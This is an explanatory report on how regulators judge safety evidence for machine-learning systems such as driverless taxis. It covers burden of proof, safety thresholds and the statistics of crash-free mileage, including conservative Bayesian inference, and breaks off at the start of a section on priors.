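# Evidence for AI safety claims in regulated industries: what counts as adequate and how it is collected

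## Safety claims, evidence and the regulators who judge them

A company that wants to sell or operate a driverless car, an aircraft, a medical device or a nuclear plant has to answer to a regulator for its safety. The company's evidence consists of test results, operating records, design documents and analyses. Engineers worked out how to produce and weigh such evidence over many decades, mostly for machines whose functions were specified in advance. Many of these products now contain machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. The most serious failures, such as a fatal crash or a release of radiation, are also rare, so a regulator may have to decide whether a product is safe enough without ever having seen it fail in one of these ways.

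A company that wants to run driverless taxis in a city might claim that they will have at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the present average for human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, covers 50 million miles a year. At exactly the claimed rate, the fleet would have one fatal crash every two years on average. At twice that rate, it would still have a better than one in three chance of having no fatal crashes in its first year.

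### The terms of a claim

A safety claim is a statement that a given version of a system, used in stated conditions, causes harm no more often than a stated level. To become one, the taxi company's sentence has to name the software version, because next month's release may drive differently. It also has to name the places, weather, users and tasks that the approval covers, which engineers in the driving industry call the "operational design domain". A fuller claim would be that release 4.2 of the software, carrying passengers on the mapped streets of one city, by day and night but not in snow, has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The company must also define which crashes count, including whether to count one in which a drunk driver runs into a stationary taxi and dies.

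A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a driverless taxi moving towards a pedestrian its cameras have missed. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its designers required. Either can occur without the other. A taxi that stops for a shadow on an empty street has failed but endangered nobody, while a taxi that exactly follows a badly drafted rule about passing school buses may create a hazard without failing.

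For a system in constant use, the natural measure is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile, flight hour or other unit of use. Other systems sit idle until something goes wrong. A reactor's emergency shutdown system may wait years for its moment, and what matters then is the probability of failure on demand: the chance that it does not work when the plant calls on it. A simple product connects the two measures:

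failure rate = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a taxi once every 100,000 miles, and emergency braking fails to prevent a death on one in 1,000 of those occasions. This hazard alone would cause one death per 100 million miles (1/100,000 × 1/1,000), which is the company's entire allowance.

### Evidence and the argument that uses it

Evidence is a record of something that somebody observed, measured or worked out, and that somebody else can check. It supports a claim only through an argument. According to *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 distinguishes evidence from the argument, which links evidence and assumptions to a claim and explains why the evidence is relevant. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, but it is sound only if the premises are also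 true.

Stroud, who works at the British safety consultancy Adelard, uses a BMW's annual roadworthiness certificates as an example of evidence. The car passed in April 2025 at 51,744 miles and again in April 2026 at 57,440 miles, though the second time the inspector noted a nail in a front tyre and a cracked rear lamp. Anyone who relied on the first certificate in March 2026 was also assuming that nothing important had worn out or broken since the inspection. Damage such as a nail in a tyre would make that assumption false.

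If a driverless taxi company has driven ten million miles without a fatal crash, that record is evidence, and a careful auditor can confirm every mile of it. A claim about the next ten million miles also depends on the streets and traffic being similar, the company having counted every crash, and the software not changing in any way that matters. People who accept the whole record can still disagree about the claim because they disagree about these assumptions.

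### Who has to prove what

In many industries a regulator, or a body acting for it, examines a product before anyone may sell it. A carmaker in the European Union needs a type approval from a national authority for each model. The designer of an airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU. Most medical devices that carry more than a minor risk go through review before sale, by the Food and Drug Administration in the United States and by independent certifying organisations, called notified bodies, in the EU. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so an authority that finds the evidence inconclusive can refuse approval without showing that the product is dangerous.

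British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil license an operator on the basis of its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operation is acceptably safe. Stroud traces this approach to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. For two centuries before the Act, Parliament had added detailed rules, usually after something had gone wrong, and the rules were hard to keep current with new technology. The Act sets employers a goal and leaves them to decide how to meet it. The offshore industry began using safety cases after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Offshore operators must now show that they have identified the major accident hazards and reduced the risks to people to a level as low as reasonably practicable.

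In the nuclear industry, a standard licence condition requires a safety case. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), places the prime responsibility for safety on the licensee, who cannot delegate it to a designer or supplier. Inspectors sample the case in proportion to the hazard. Licensees have some freedom in choosing their evidence, since they may depart from ONR's principles if they can demonstrate equivalent safety by another route. The licensee bears the burden of proof, as the applicant does in a type approval, but must keep meeting it throughout the plant's life, because ONR expects a valid safety case at every stage from early design to decommissioning.

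In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet them. The manufacturer needs a basis for its certificate, but it does not have to convince anyone before it starts selling. NHTSA investigates when a vehicle on the market appears not to meet the standards, and it then has to find the evidence that something is wrong. These investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). The agency can require a recall if it finds a breach of the standards, a defect or an unreasonable risk.

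Tesla's Cybercab is a current test of this arrangement. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a driverless car that has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and which the company had certified as meeting every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. The audit, described in NHTSA's opening notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and concerns the process and data behind the certificate, including how far Tesla had decided that some standards do not apply to such a car. The agency asked Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered, but Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version of its answers contains no information.

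The audit has large financial stakes. A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet the standards can ask for an exemption, but the law caps exempt production at 2,500 vehicles a year, and Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes a Tesla strategy that depends on building millions of Cybercabs. Amazon's Zoox certified its own driverless taxi in 2022 and now has a temporary exemption instead. NHTSA cannot count on its own tests to settle whether a vehicle meets the standards. The test procedures in the standards govern the agency's testing, and a manufacturer need not design a vehicle so that the agency can carry them out (NHTSA, 2020).

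The federal standards cover the car's equipment, such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. None of them yet specifies how well an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task without a person supervising it, has to drive. For now, the taxi company could meet every federal vehicle standard without stating its fatal crash rate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, an announcement from the summer of 2026, includes a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first standards for driving performance. The federal rulemaking agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, lists a plan for "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving competence.

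NHTSA gets evidence about how automated cars drive mostly after they are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about Tesla's robotaxis supported by three links to video footage. The agency must decide on that evidence whether to take the matter further. The Congressional Research Service found that 34 states had passed their own laws on automated vehicles by June 2025, with differing rules on permits and on whether a backup driver must be present.

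Congress has considered a mixture of the British and American arrangements. Under a draft bill that a House committee discussed in January 2026, carmakers would have to submit a safety case to NHTSA for any automated driving system, but they could certify it themselves, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill would therefore require a safety case, as Britain does, but without Britain's burden of proof. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, this would be unlike any existing federal vehicle standard, because the law requires such standards to be stated in objective terms. Driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles may get a separate federal framework, which another House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

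The burden of proof matters so much here because rare failures leave the evidence inconclusive. If the taxi fleet finishes its first year without a fatal crash, nobody can yet show whether the company's claim is true. A regulator who must give permission first can withhold it on that record, but one who polices afterwards has no fatal crash to act on, so the taxis keep running.

### What learned software takes away

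A regulator can draw confidence in conventional software from the way engineers built it. They specify what the system should do for every input, break the specification into smaller requirements, write code for each requirement, and test the code against that requirement. If the program fails, somebody made a mistake, and a reviewer can in principle trace the mistake and remove it. The records linking each requirement to its code and tests are themselves evidence, and regulators have often relied heavily on them when judging the risk of very rare failures.

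Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, explains why machine learning breaks this trail, starting with the specification. Nobody can write down what every possible pedestrian looks like to a camera, and Adelard points out that if anybody could, ordinary code could probably do the job. Designers instead write a general requirement, such as "identify humans in the image", and collect labelled examples, which act as the real specification. If hardly any of the examples show a person in a wheelchair, the taxi has learned from a specification that nearly omits wheelchair users, though its designers never meant to leave them out.

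The taxi's finished system contains a very large set of numbers, adjusted together during training, and no line of code for giving way to pedestrians. When the taxi misjudges a scene, engineers cannot trace the error to a faulty instruction or correct it in isolation. They change the data or the model and retrain, which can alter the system's response to every input, including those it handled well before. Adelard concludes that each such change requires repeating all the testing. With ordinary software, engineers can often test the new feature and rerun a set of checks on the old ones.

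Each test also provides less evidence about a learned system than about a conventional one. If a conventional brake controller works at 30 and 40 miles per hour, an engineer has some reason to expect it to work at 35. Learned systems often lack this smoothness. A small change in an image can produce a very different output, so success on two inputs is weak evidence about the inputs between them. There are far too many possible camera images to test them all.

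British nuclear regulators expect the justification of any computer-based system to rest on both excellent production by the supplier and an independent examination of the result. Adelard finds that both are weaker for AI. Good practice for developing AI is still changing, and independent examiners can often do little more with a trained model than feed it inputs and observe the outputs. Analysts can still use some older methods, such as proving that the code that runs the model will not crash, though this does not show whether the model recognises a pedestrian.

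Adelard's case argues from how the technology works, without measuring how much each loss reduces confidence, and it applies with less force to very simple models. Examiners can license human drivers after a short test, without a written specification, because they have a century of experience of what people who pass such a test go on to do. They have no comparable experience with a new driving system, so the example of human drivers does little to undermine Adelard's case.

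A fixed, trained model normally makes the same mistake on the same input, so its failures are not really random. But because nobody can say in advance which inputs will cause them, Adelard considers it more practical to treat the failures as if they were random and estimate how often they happen. This approach relies much more on counting miles and crashes. That count is harder to keep because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, companies update automated vehicles frequently, and the new version may not perform like the one that drove the miles.

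### What the taxi company could offer

Researchers, companies and regulators have not agreed on a preferred method for assessing automated vehicles. The taxi company could draw on any of these kinds of evidence:

- The fleet's operating record gives the miles it has driven and the crashes it has had.
- A human benchmark gives the rate at which people driving in the same conditions have the same kinds of crash.
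- Records from earlier software versions add miles, if the company can argue that they bear on the current one.
- Trials before approval put the taxis on closed tracks, or on public roads with a person ready to take over.
- Simulation runs the driving software through traffic that a computer generates.
- Rare-event sampling makes dangerous situations frequent in simulation and then corrects the count to recover their true probability.
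- Estimates from parts combine how often each dangerous situation arises with how often the taxi mishandles it.
- Near misses supply a larger number of events from which analysts can try to infer the number of fatal crashes.
- Design evidence documents how engineers specified, trained, built and checked the system.
- Mathematical proof establishes that some part of the system cannot break a stated rule, given stated assumptions.
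- In-service monitoring collects and reports safety data after the taxis have gone into use.

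## How safe is safe enough: the threshold a claim must meet

Suppose a driverless taxi company claims that its cars have at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The company can try to show this with test results, but no test result can show that the rate is safe enough. That depends on the threshold, the level of risk or performance that a regulator requires. Regulators use four main kinds of threshold: an absolute failure rate, a comparison with people doing the same task, a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, and a weighing of benefit against risk.

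### Absolute rates

The best-known absolute rate comes from aviation. Certification guidance for large aircraft in Europe and the United States allows a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, no more than once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). The European guidance explains where the number came from. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that tenth, or one accident in ten million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily as the guidance admits, that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 different ways, and shared the allowance equally:

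10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

Aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. This matters when people apply the limit to other machines, such as cars. At an average of 30 miles per hour, one fatal crash per 100 million miles is 3 × 10^-7 per hour. That is 300 times aviation's limit for one type of failure, but only three times its allowance for all of an aircraft's systems together.

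Factories, railways and process plants often use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function in continuous use, level 1 allows between 10^-6 and 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between 10^-9 and 10^-8. For a function that is needed only occasionally, the levels limit the probability of failure on demand instead. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without an automatic shutdown, and its owner can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which falls in level 3.

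Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware that fails at random, but they are not expected to measure them directly for software under either IEC 61508 or aviation's software standard, DO-178C. IEC 61508 recommends more rigorous development methods at each higher safety integrity level, and DO-178C also sets levels of rigour without converting them into failure rates.

### Reasonable practicability and medical benefit

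In British law, a precaution is reasonably practicable unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. Suppose an extra sensor would cost a British taxi company £200,000 a year across its fleet and prevent one death every five years. That is £1 million per death prevented, about half of what the British government is willing to spend to prevent a road death, so the company would have to fit the sensor, even if its taxis were already safer than any human driver. If the sensor cost £50 million per death prevented, the company could probably refuse. The threshold rises as precautions become cheaper, so a company that met it last year may not meet it now.

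Medical regulators ask whether a device's probable benefits to patients outweigh its probable risks. Consider software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and misses 10 cases in every 100. Patients would be worse off if it replaced hospital specialists who miss five. In a rural clinic where nobody else would examine the photographs, it would find 90 cases that would otherwise be missed. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in one place and not in the other. This reasoning is harder to apply to driverless taxis, because the patient who bears the risk of a medical device usually also gets the benefit, while a pedestrian hit by a taxi may have gained nothing from it.

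### Which human driver?

Human drivers offer an obvious comparison for automated ones, but a regulator has to decide which human drivers to use. In a joint report of January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
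- safer overall than the average human driver.

Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions recommended that the law require the government to choose and publish a standard.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide the transport secretary in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent" to careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits.

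The UK government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the phrase as the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. The department argues that this standard demands more than the average driver achieves, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. It also matches the standard in the draft of what is now UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving. In the department's view, a stricter British standard could delay the vehicles and their safety benefits, and nobody had defined one.

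### Behaviour instead of crash rates

The draft's ten principles mostly describe how a vehicle should drive. It should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and operate only within its design limits. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small for some years to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and crash records arrive only after the minister has had to decide. A fair human benchmark is also hard to set, because risk varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Before approval, officials can observe a vehicle's behaviour in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. People in the department's public workshops also found it natural to describe good driving in terms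 of behaviour.

The argument depends on the premise that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. The department gives no evidence for this. Experience supports the link for human drivers but not yet for a new automated driving system, which might drive faultlessly for an examiner and still fail to recognise some pedestrians. Following the rules can also create danger. In *Automated vehicles* (2025), the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents gives the example of a vehicle that stops abruptly at an amber light and is hit from behind by a driver who expected it to continue.

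Before drafting the principles, the government asked for evidence on what they should contain. A companion paper with the same main title, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), summarises the 80 responses. A number of respondents called "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines that never get tired or drunk, and said it implied accepting the current number of road deaths. A few doubted that anyone could define it, since courts have never set an absolute standard. Some industry respondents considered the comparison with people unnecessary and wanted regulators to judge the manufacturer's safety case instead.

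RoSPA wanted careful human driving to be "a floor, not a ceiling". It accepted that a higher standard might delay the technology, but thought this better than early crashes that would halt deployment and damage public trust. Other respondents feared that a higher standard would raise costs, keep companies out of the market and postpone the reduction in deaths. One thought it might make the vehicles seem too cautious to other drivers. The size of the delay matters a great deal, but neither side estimated it.

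The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The statement was still a draft in late November, when Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) reported the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that it sets no competence requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The minister Simon Lightwood told Parliament that it would receive the statement for approval in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

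### A fleet that beats the average driver

The choice of threshold matters most for a fleet that is safer than the average driver but not as safe as a sober, careful one. Suppose, using invented figures, that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while drunk, distracted and reckless drivers cover the other 10% and have 4.6. The average is then 1.0 (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6). A taxi fleet with a rate of 0.8 is 20% below the average but a third above the rate for careful drivers.

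| Threshold | Does the fleet meet it? | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| One fatal crash per 100 million miles | Yes | The fleet's crashes and miles |
| 10^-9 fatal crashes per hour | No, by a factor of about 240 at 30 mph | The fleet's crashes and hours, over a very long period |
| Safer than the average driver | Yes | Crash rates of all drivers on the same roads at the same times |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | No | Crashes and miles of careful drivers alone |
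| As safe as a driver who causes no accident through their own fault | Only if others caused its crashes | Investigators' findings on fault |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Only if no worthwhile precaution remains | Cost and effect of each available precaution |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Depends on who gains and who is hurt | Passengers' alternatives, and who the victims are |

The data for the careful driver are the hardest to collect. Police may record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive without crashing. Studies that put cameras in volunteers' cars could estimate this, though volunteers may drive better than other people. The definition can also become circular because, as RoSPA points out, even careful and competent drivers have momentary lapses. If analysts reclassify a driver as careless because of the lapse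 that caused a crash, the remaining "careful" drivers will have an unrealistically good record. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the drivers before any crash happens. The Dutch vehicle authority is taking such an approach for automated lane keeping, defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

Whether the fleet meets the British Act's second aim, making the roads safer, depends on whose driving it replaces. The taxis raise the rate of fatal crashes from 0.6 to 0.8 if every passenger would otherwise have driven carefully, but cut it from 4.6 to 0.8 if every passenger would have driven drunk or recklessly. Assuming they add no new trips, the taxis break even when 5% of the miles they replace would have been driven drunk or recklessly (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.8). A late-night service outside bars might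 easily exceed 5%, while a service that replaces professional drivers might not. The same fleet can therefore achieve one of the Act's aims and miss the other. A crash database alone would not help to settle whether a fleet makes the roads safer, but surveys of how passengers would otherwise have travelled would.

### Should the law fix a number?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that the main AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable without stating how much risk is acceptable. These laws and frameworks include the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set a maximum probability of failure, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone tests the system against that number using a sampling method called RoMA.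 They separate the two steps because no experiment can determine how much harm a society should accept. They compare the decision to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some deaths in exchange for mobility. Publishing the number would let the people at risk see the decision and contest it.

The EU AI Act supports much of their complaint. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk of a high-risk AI system "is judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Article 9 does also require testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. But the Act generally lets the company that makes the system choose these thresholds, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to set them.

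The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The Act as passed also leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety laws, so its Article 9 would not directly govern the automatic emergency brake that Levy and Perl use as their worked example.

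The target and the test in that example also use different measures. Levy and Perl take their target of 10^-9 per operating hour from aviation, but their method estimates the chance that the software misclassifies an altered image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, and not every misread image causes a crash. Without a rule for converting the chance per image into an hourly rate, the brake could pass the test and still miss the target by a wide margin.

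A single number also may not show who gets hurt. A fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more cyclists, which is why one of the British draft principles is to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. A company that has met its number also has less reason to improve safety further, although a legislator could keep the duty of reasonable practicability alongside the number.

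These objections are reasons not to rely on a number alone, but regulators still need one, because approving a taxi fleet means accepting some rate of death, whether or not anyone writes it down. Britain has mostly postponed the question. The 2024 Act requires the transport secretary to report every year on how far automated vehicles are meeting the Act's two aims, and such a report would be hard to write without crash rates and a human benchmark.

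A harder problem is that nobody may be able to check whether a system meets the threshold. Levy and Perl suggest calculating in advance how many tests are needed, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average. For a limit of 10^-9 and 99% confidence, it requires about 2.3 × 10^18 independent tests, which would take some 73,000 years at a million tests a second. A formula for the case where no failures occur reduces this to about 4.6 billion tests.

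## How much failure-free operation a claim needs

Suppose a taxi fleet has fatal crashes at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and one crash doesn't change the chance of another. The chance that the fleet drives t miles without a fatal crash is then exp(−λt). At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, that chance is 37% for 100 million miles, 14% for 200 million and 5% for 300 million.

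An analyst with a clean record can turn this round and ask which rates would have made such a record unlikely. By a common convention, "unlikely" means a chance of 5% or less, and exp(−λt) falls to 5% when λt reaches 3.0. This gives a simple rule:

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / t

A company that claims at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles needs about 300 million miles without one to support the claim with 95% confidence. If its 1,000 taxis together drive 50 million miles a year, that takes six years. For 99% confidence, they need about 460 million miles, which takes about nine years. For aviation's limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, 95% confidence requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation.

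These are classical confidence levels. A level of 95% means that a fleet worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The probability that this fleet meets the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely the fleet was to be safe before any driving was recorded.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock from the American research institute RAND, calculates that an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A post on the blog Driverless Future objected that the report should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several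 people, and this raised the figure to 291 million miles. The choice of harm changes the figure far more than this correction does. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives only about 4 million miles without a reported injury.

A fleet whose true fatal-crash rate is half the claimed limit would still probably fail the test of driving 300 million miles with no fatal crashes. It would have 1.5 fatal crashes on average over that distance, and only a 22% chance of having none. For a fleet to have an 80% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about a thirteenth of the limit.

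### When a crash does happen

The taxi company can still support its claim after one fatal crash, but it needs more miles to do so. The analyst now asks which crash rates would have made at most one crash unlikely. The chance of at most one crash is exp(−λt) × (1 + λt), which falls to 5% when λt reaches 4.74. The fleet therefore needs about 474 million miles in total, 174 million more than before. With two crashes, it needs about 630 million in total.

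But the company has to choose its test in advance. Suppose it plans to stop at 300 million miles if there have been no crashes, and otherwise to continue to 474 million and pass if there has been no second crash. A fleet exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing at 300 million miles and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 474 million. The company would report 95% confidence even though such a fleet would pass 7.6% of the time, and each further extension would raise that chance.

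A regulator needs data on many crashes to estimate the rate itself rather than just show that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the fatality rate were close to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths. Their assumed fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far.

### The infeasibility argument

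Engineers faced this problem in aircraft long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method could show that life-critical software fails as rarely as it must. If the allowed probability of failure is 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years, on average, for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year in *Validation of ultra-high dependability for software-based systems*.

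Fixing each fault that testers find, and counting the improvement, doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical, because the common bugs show up early and the rare ones are left for last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

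Another hope was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Independence is even harder to check when the versions rarely fail. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as independence would imply. A century of testing would most likely show no shared failures.

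Butler and Finelli disliked both of the choices they saw, which were to accept a less demanding target or to give up measuring reliability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022) that Western aviation regulators gave up measuring it and rely on development standards such as DO-178C.

### What a clean record assumes

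The 3/t rule rests on four premises, and people have raised objections to all of them.

A claim based on failure-free operation assumes that the system stays the same. Frequent software updates break this assumption, though methods such as the one in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) try to reuse part of the old record. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the overall crash rate might still hold steady when the learned driving software changes, if a simple, separate safety system catches most of its dangerous errors. The paper presents this only as a first approximation, because new driving software makes different errors for the safety system to catch.

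The miles must also represent future use. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving. Suppose 5% of a taxi fleet's future miles will be in snow, but none of its 300 million miles without a fatal crash were. A rate of one fatal crash per 5 million snowy miles would use up the company's whole allowance, and the record would not show it. If a company instead tests on harder roads than its customers will use, the record understates the cars' safety.

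The assumption that each mile is independent of the next is harder to defend. A sudden storm could make several taxis crash on the same afternoon. If fatal crashes always came in threes, a fleet with the same crash rate per mile would have a third as many afternoons with fatal crashes, so it would more often have a clean record by luck. The company would then need 900 million miles instead of 300 million. Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation when accidents are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes doubt about independence in the calculation. Oddly, a record containing some failures can then support growing confidence. A plausible reason is that some failures rule out the possibility that a long run of successes is just one success repeated many times.

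Finally, somebody must notice every failure. This is easy for fatal crashes but much harder for the misread images or late braking that analysts may count instead. If the company misses half the failures, it needs twice as many miles. Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking whether a program's answer is right can take longer than producing it. Records can also be vague about what went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) handles two failures of uncertain type by calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and keeping the lowest.

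Most of these objections lengthen the required testing, so they do little to weaken the argument that it is infeasible. A stronger objection is that the argument leaves out what the assessor knew before the test began.

### What prior belief adds

An assessor who has read a fleet's design documents and simulation results already has some opinion of its safety. Bayesian statistics can combine that opinion with the driving record, but the usual method requires a probability for every possible crash rate. No assessor's opinion is that detailed, so they have to invent some of the probabilities, and when the record contains no crashes, the invented ones can determine the result. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method gives the most pessimistic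 conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record.

Suppose the assessor will say only that, with probability q, the fleet's rate is at most e, which is some way below the limit p. The most cautious assignment of probabilities consistent with that statement is the one under which a clean record helps the claim least. It places all of q exactly at e, because a fleet with that rate is the least likely of those at or below e to have stayed free of crashes. It places nothing between e and p, because fleets in that range also meet the limit and would help the company's claim. The remaining 1 − q goes just above p, where a fleet that exceeds the limit has its best chance of getting through t miles without a crash.

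Only two possible fleets are left, one with rate e and one with a rate barely above p. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest probability, after t clean miles, that the fleet meets the limit:

q·exp(−et) / [q·exp(−et) + (1 − q)·exp(−pt)]

Suppose the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles (p = 10^-8), a good fleet is ten times safer (e = 10^-9), and the fleet being assessed has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash. A good fleet had a 90% chance of such a record and a fleet at the limit had a 37% chance, so the record multiplies the odds that the fleet is good by about 2.5. An assessor who was 90% confident that the fleet was good (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 96% confident (22 to 1), and one who started at 50% ends at 71%.

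| Prior confidence q | After 100 million clean miles | After 300 million clean miles | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 99% | 83 million |
| 0.5 | 71% | 94% | 327 million |
| 0.1 | 21% | 62% | 571 million |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example. With 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than human drivers, the claim required 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it required 476 million. The comparison is loose because the 95% is now the probability that the claim is true, but it shows how much the required mileage can depend on the prior.

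The method cannot support a claim of a crash rate below e, however far the fleet drives without a crash, because the opponent can assign every good fleet a rate of exactly e. An assessor who wants to claim a lower rate has to justify a stronger prior belief.

A crash weakens the claim far more here than in the classical calculation, because it changes the opponent's best choice. A nearly perfect fleet would almost never have crashed, so the opponent now moves the good fleets from e to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10^-15 per mile, reasoning that tyres and engines sometimes fail even if the software is flawless. In the example above, one fatal crash in the 100 million miles would cut the confident assessor's 96% to about two in a million. Returning to 95% would take 1.7 billion miles in total, or 540 million if the assessor could justify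 a floor of 10^-10.

So the answer after one crash depends heavily on a number that the formula doesn't use when there have been no crashes. The method seems too harsh, because it treats someone who expected a very good fleet as if they had expected a flawless one. Still, a company that relies on a strong prior to save 200 million miles should know how much it stands to lose from its first fatal crash.

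### Where the prior could come from

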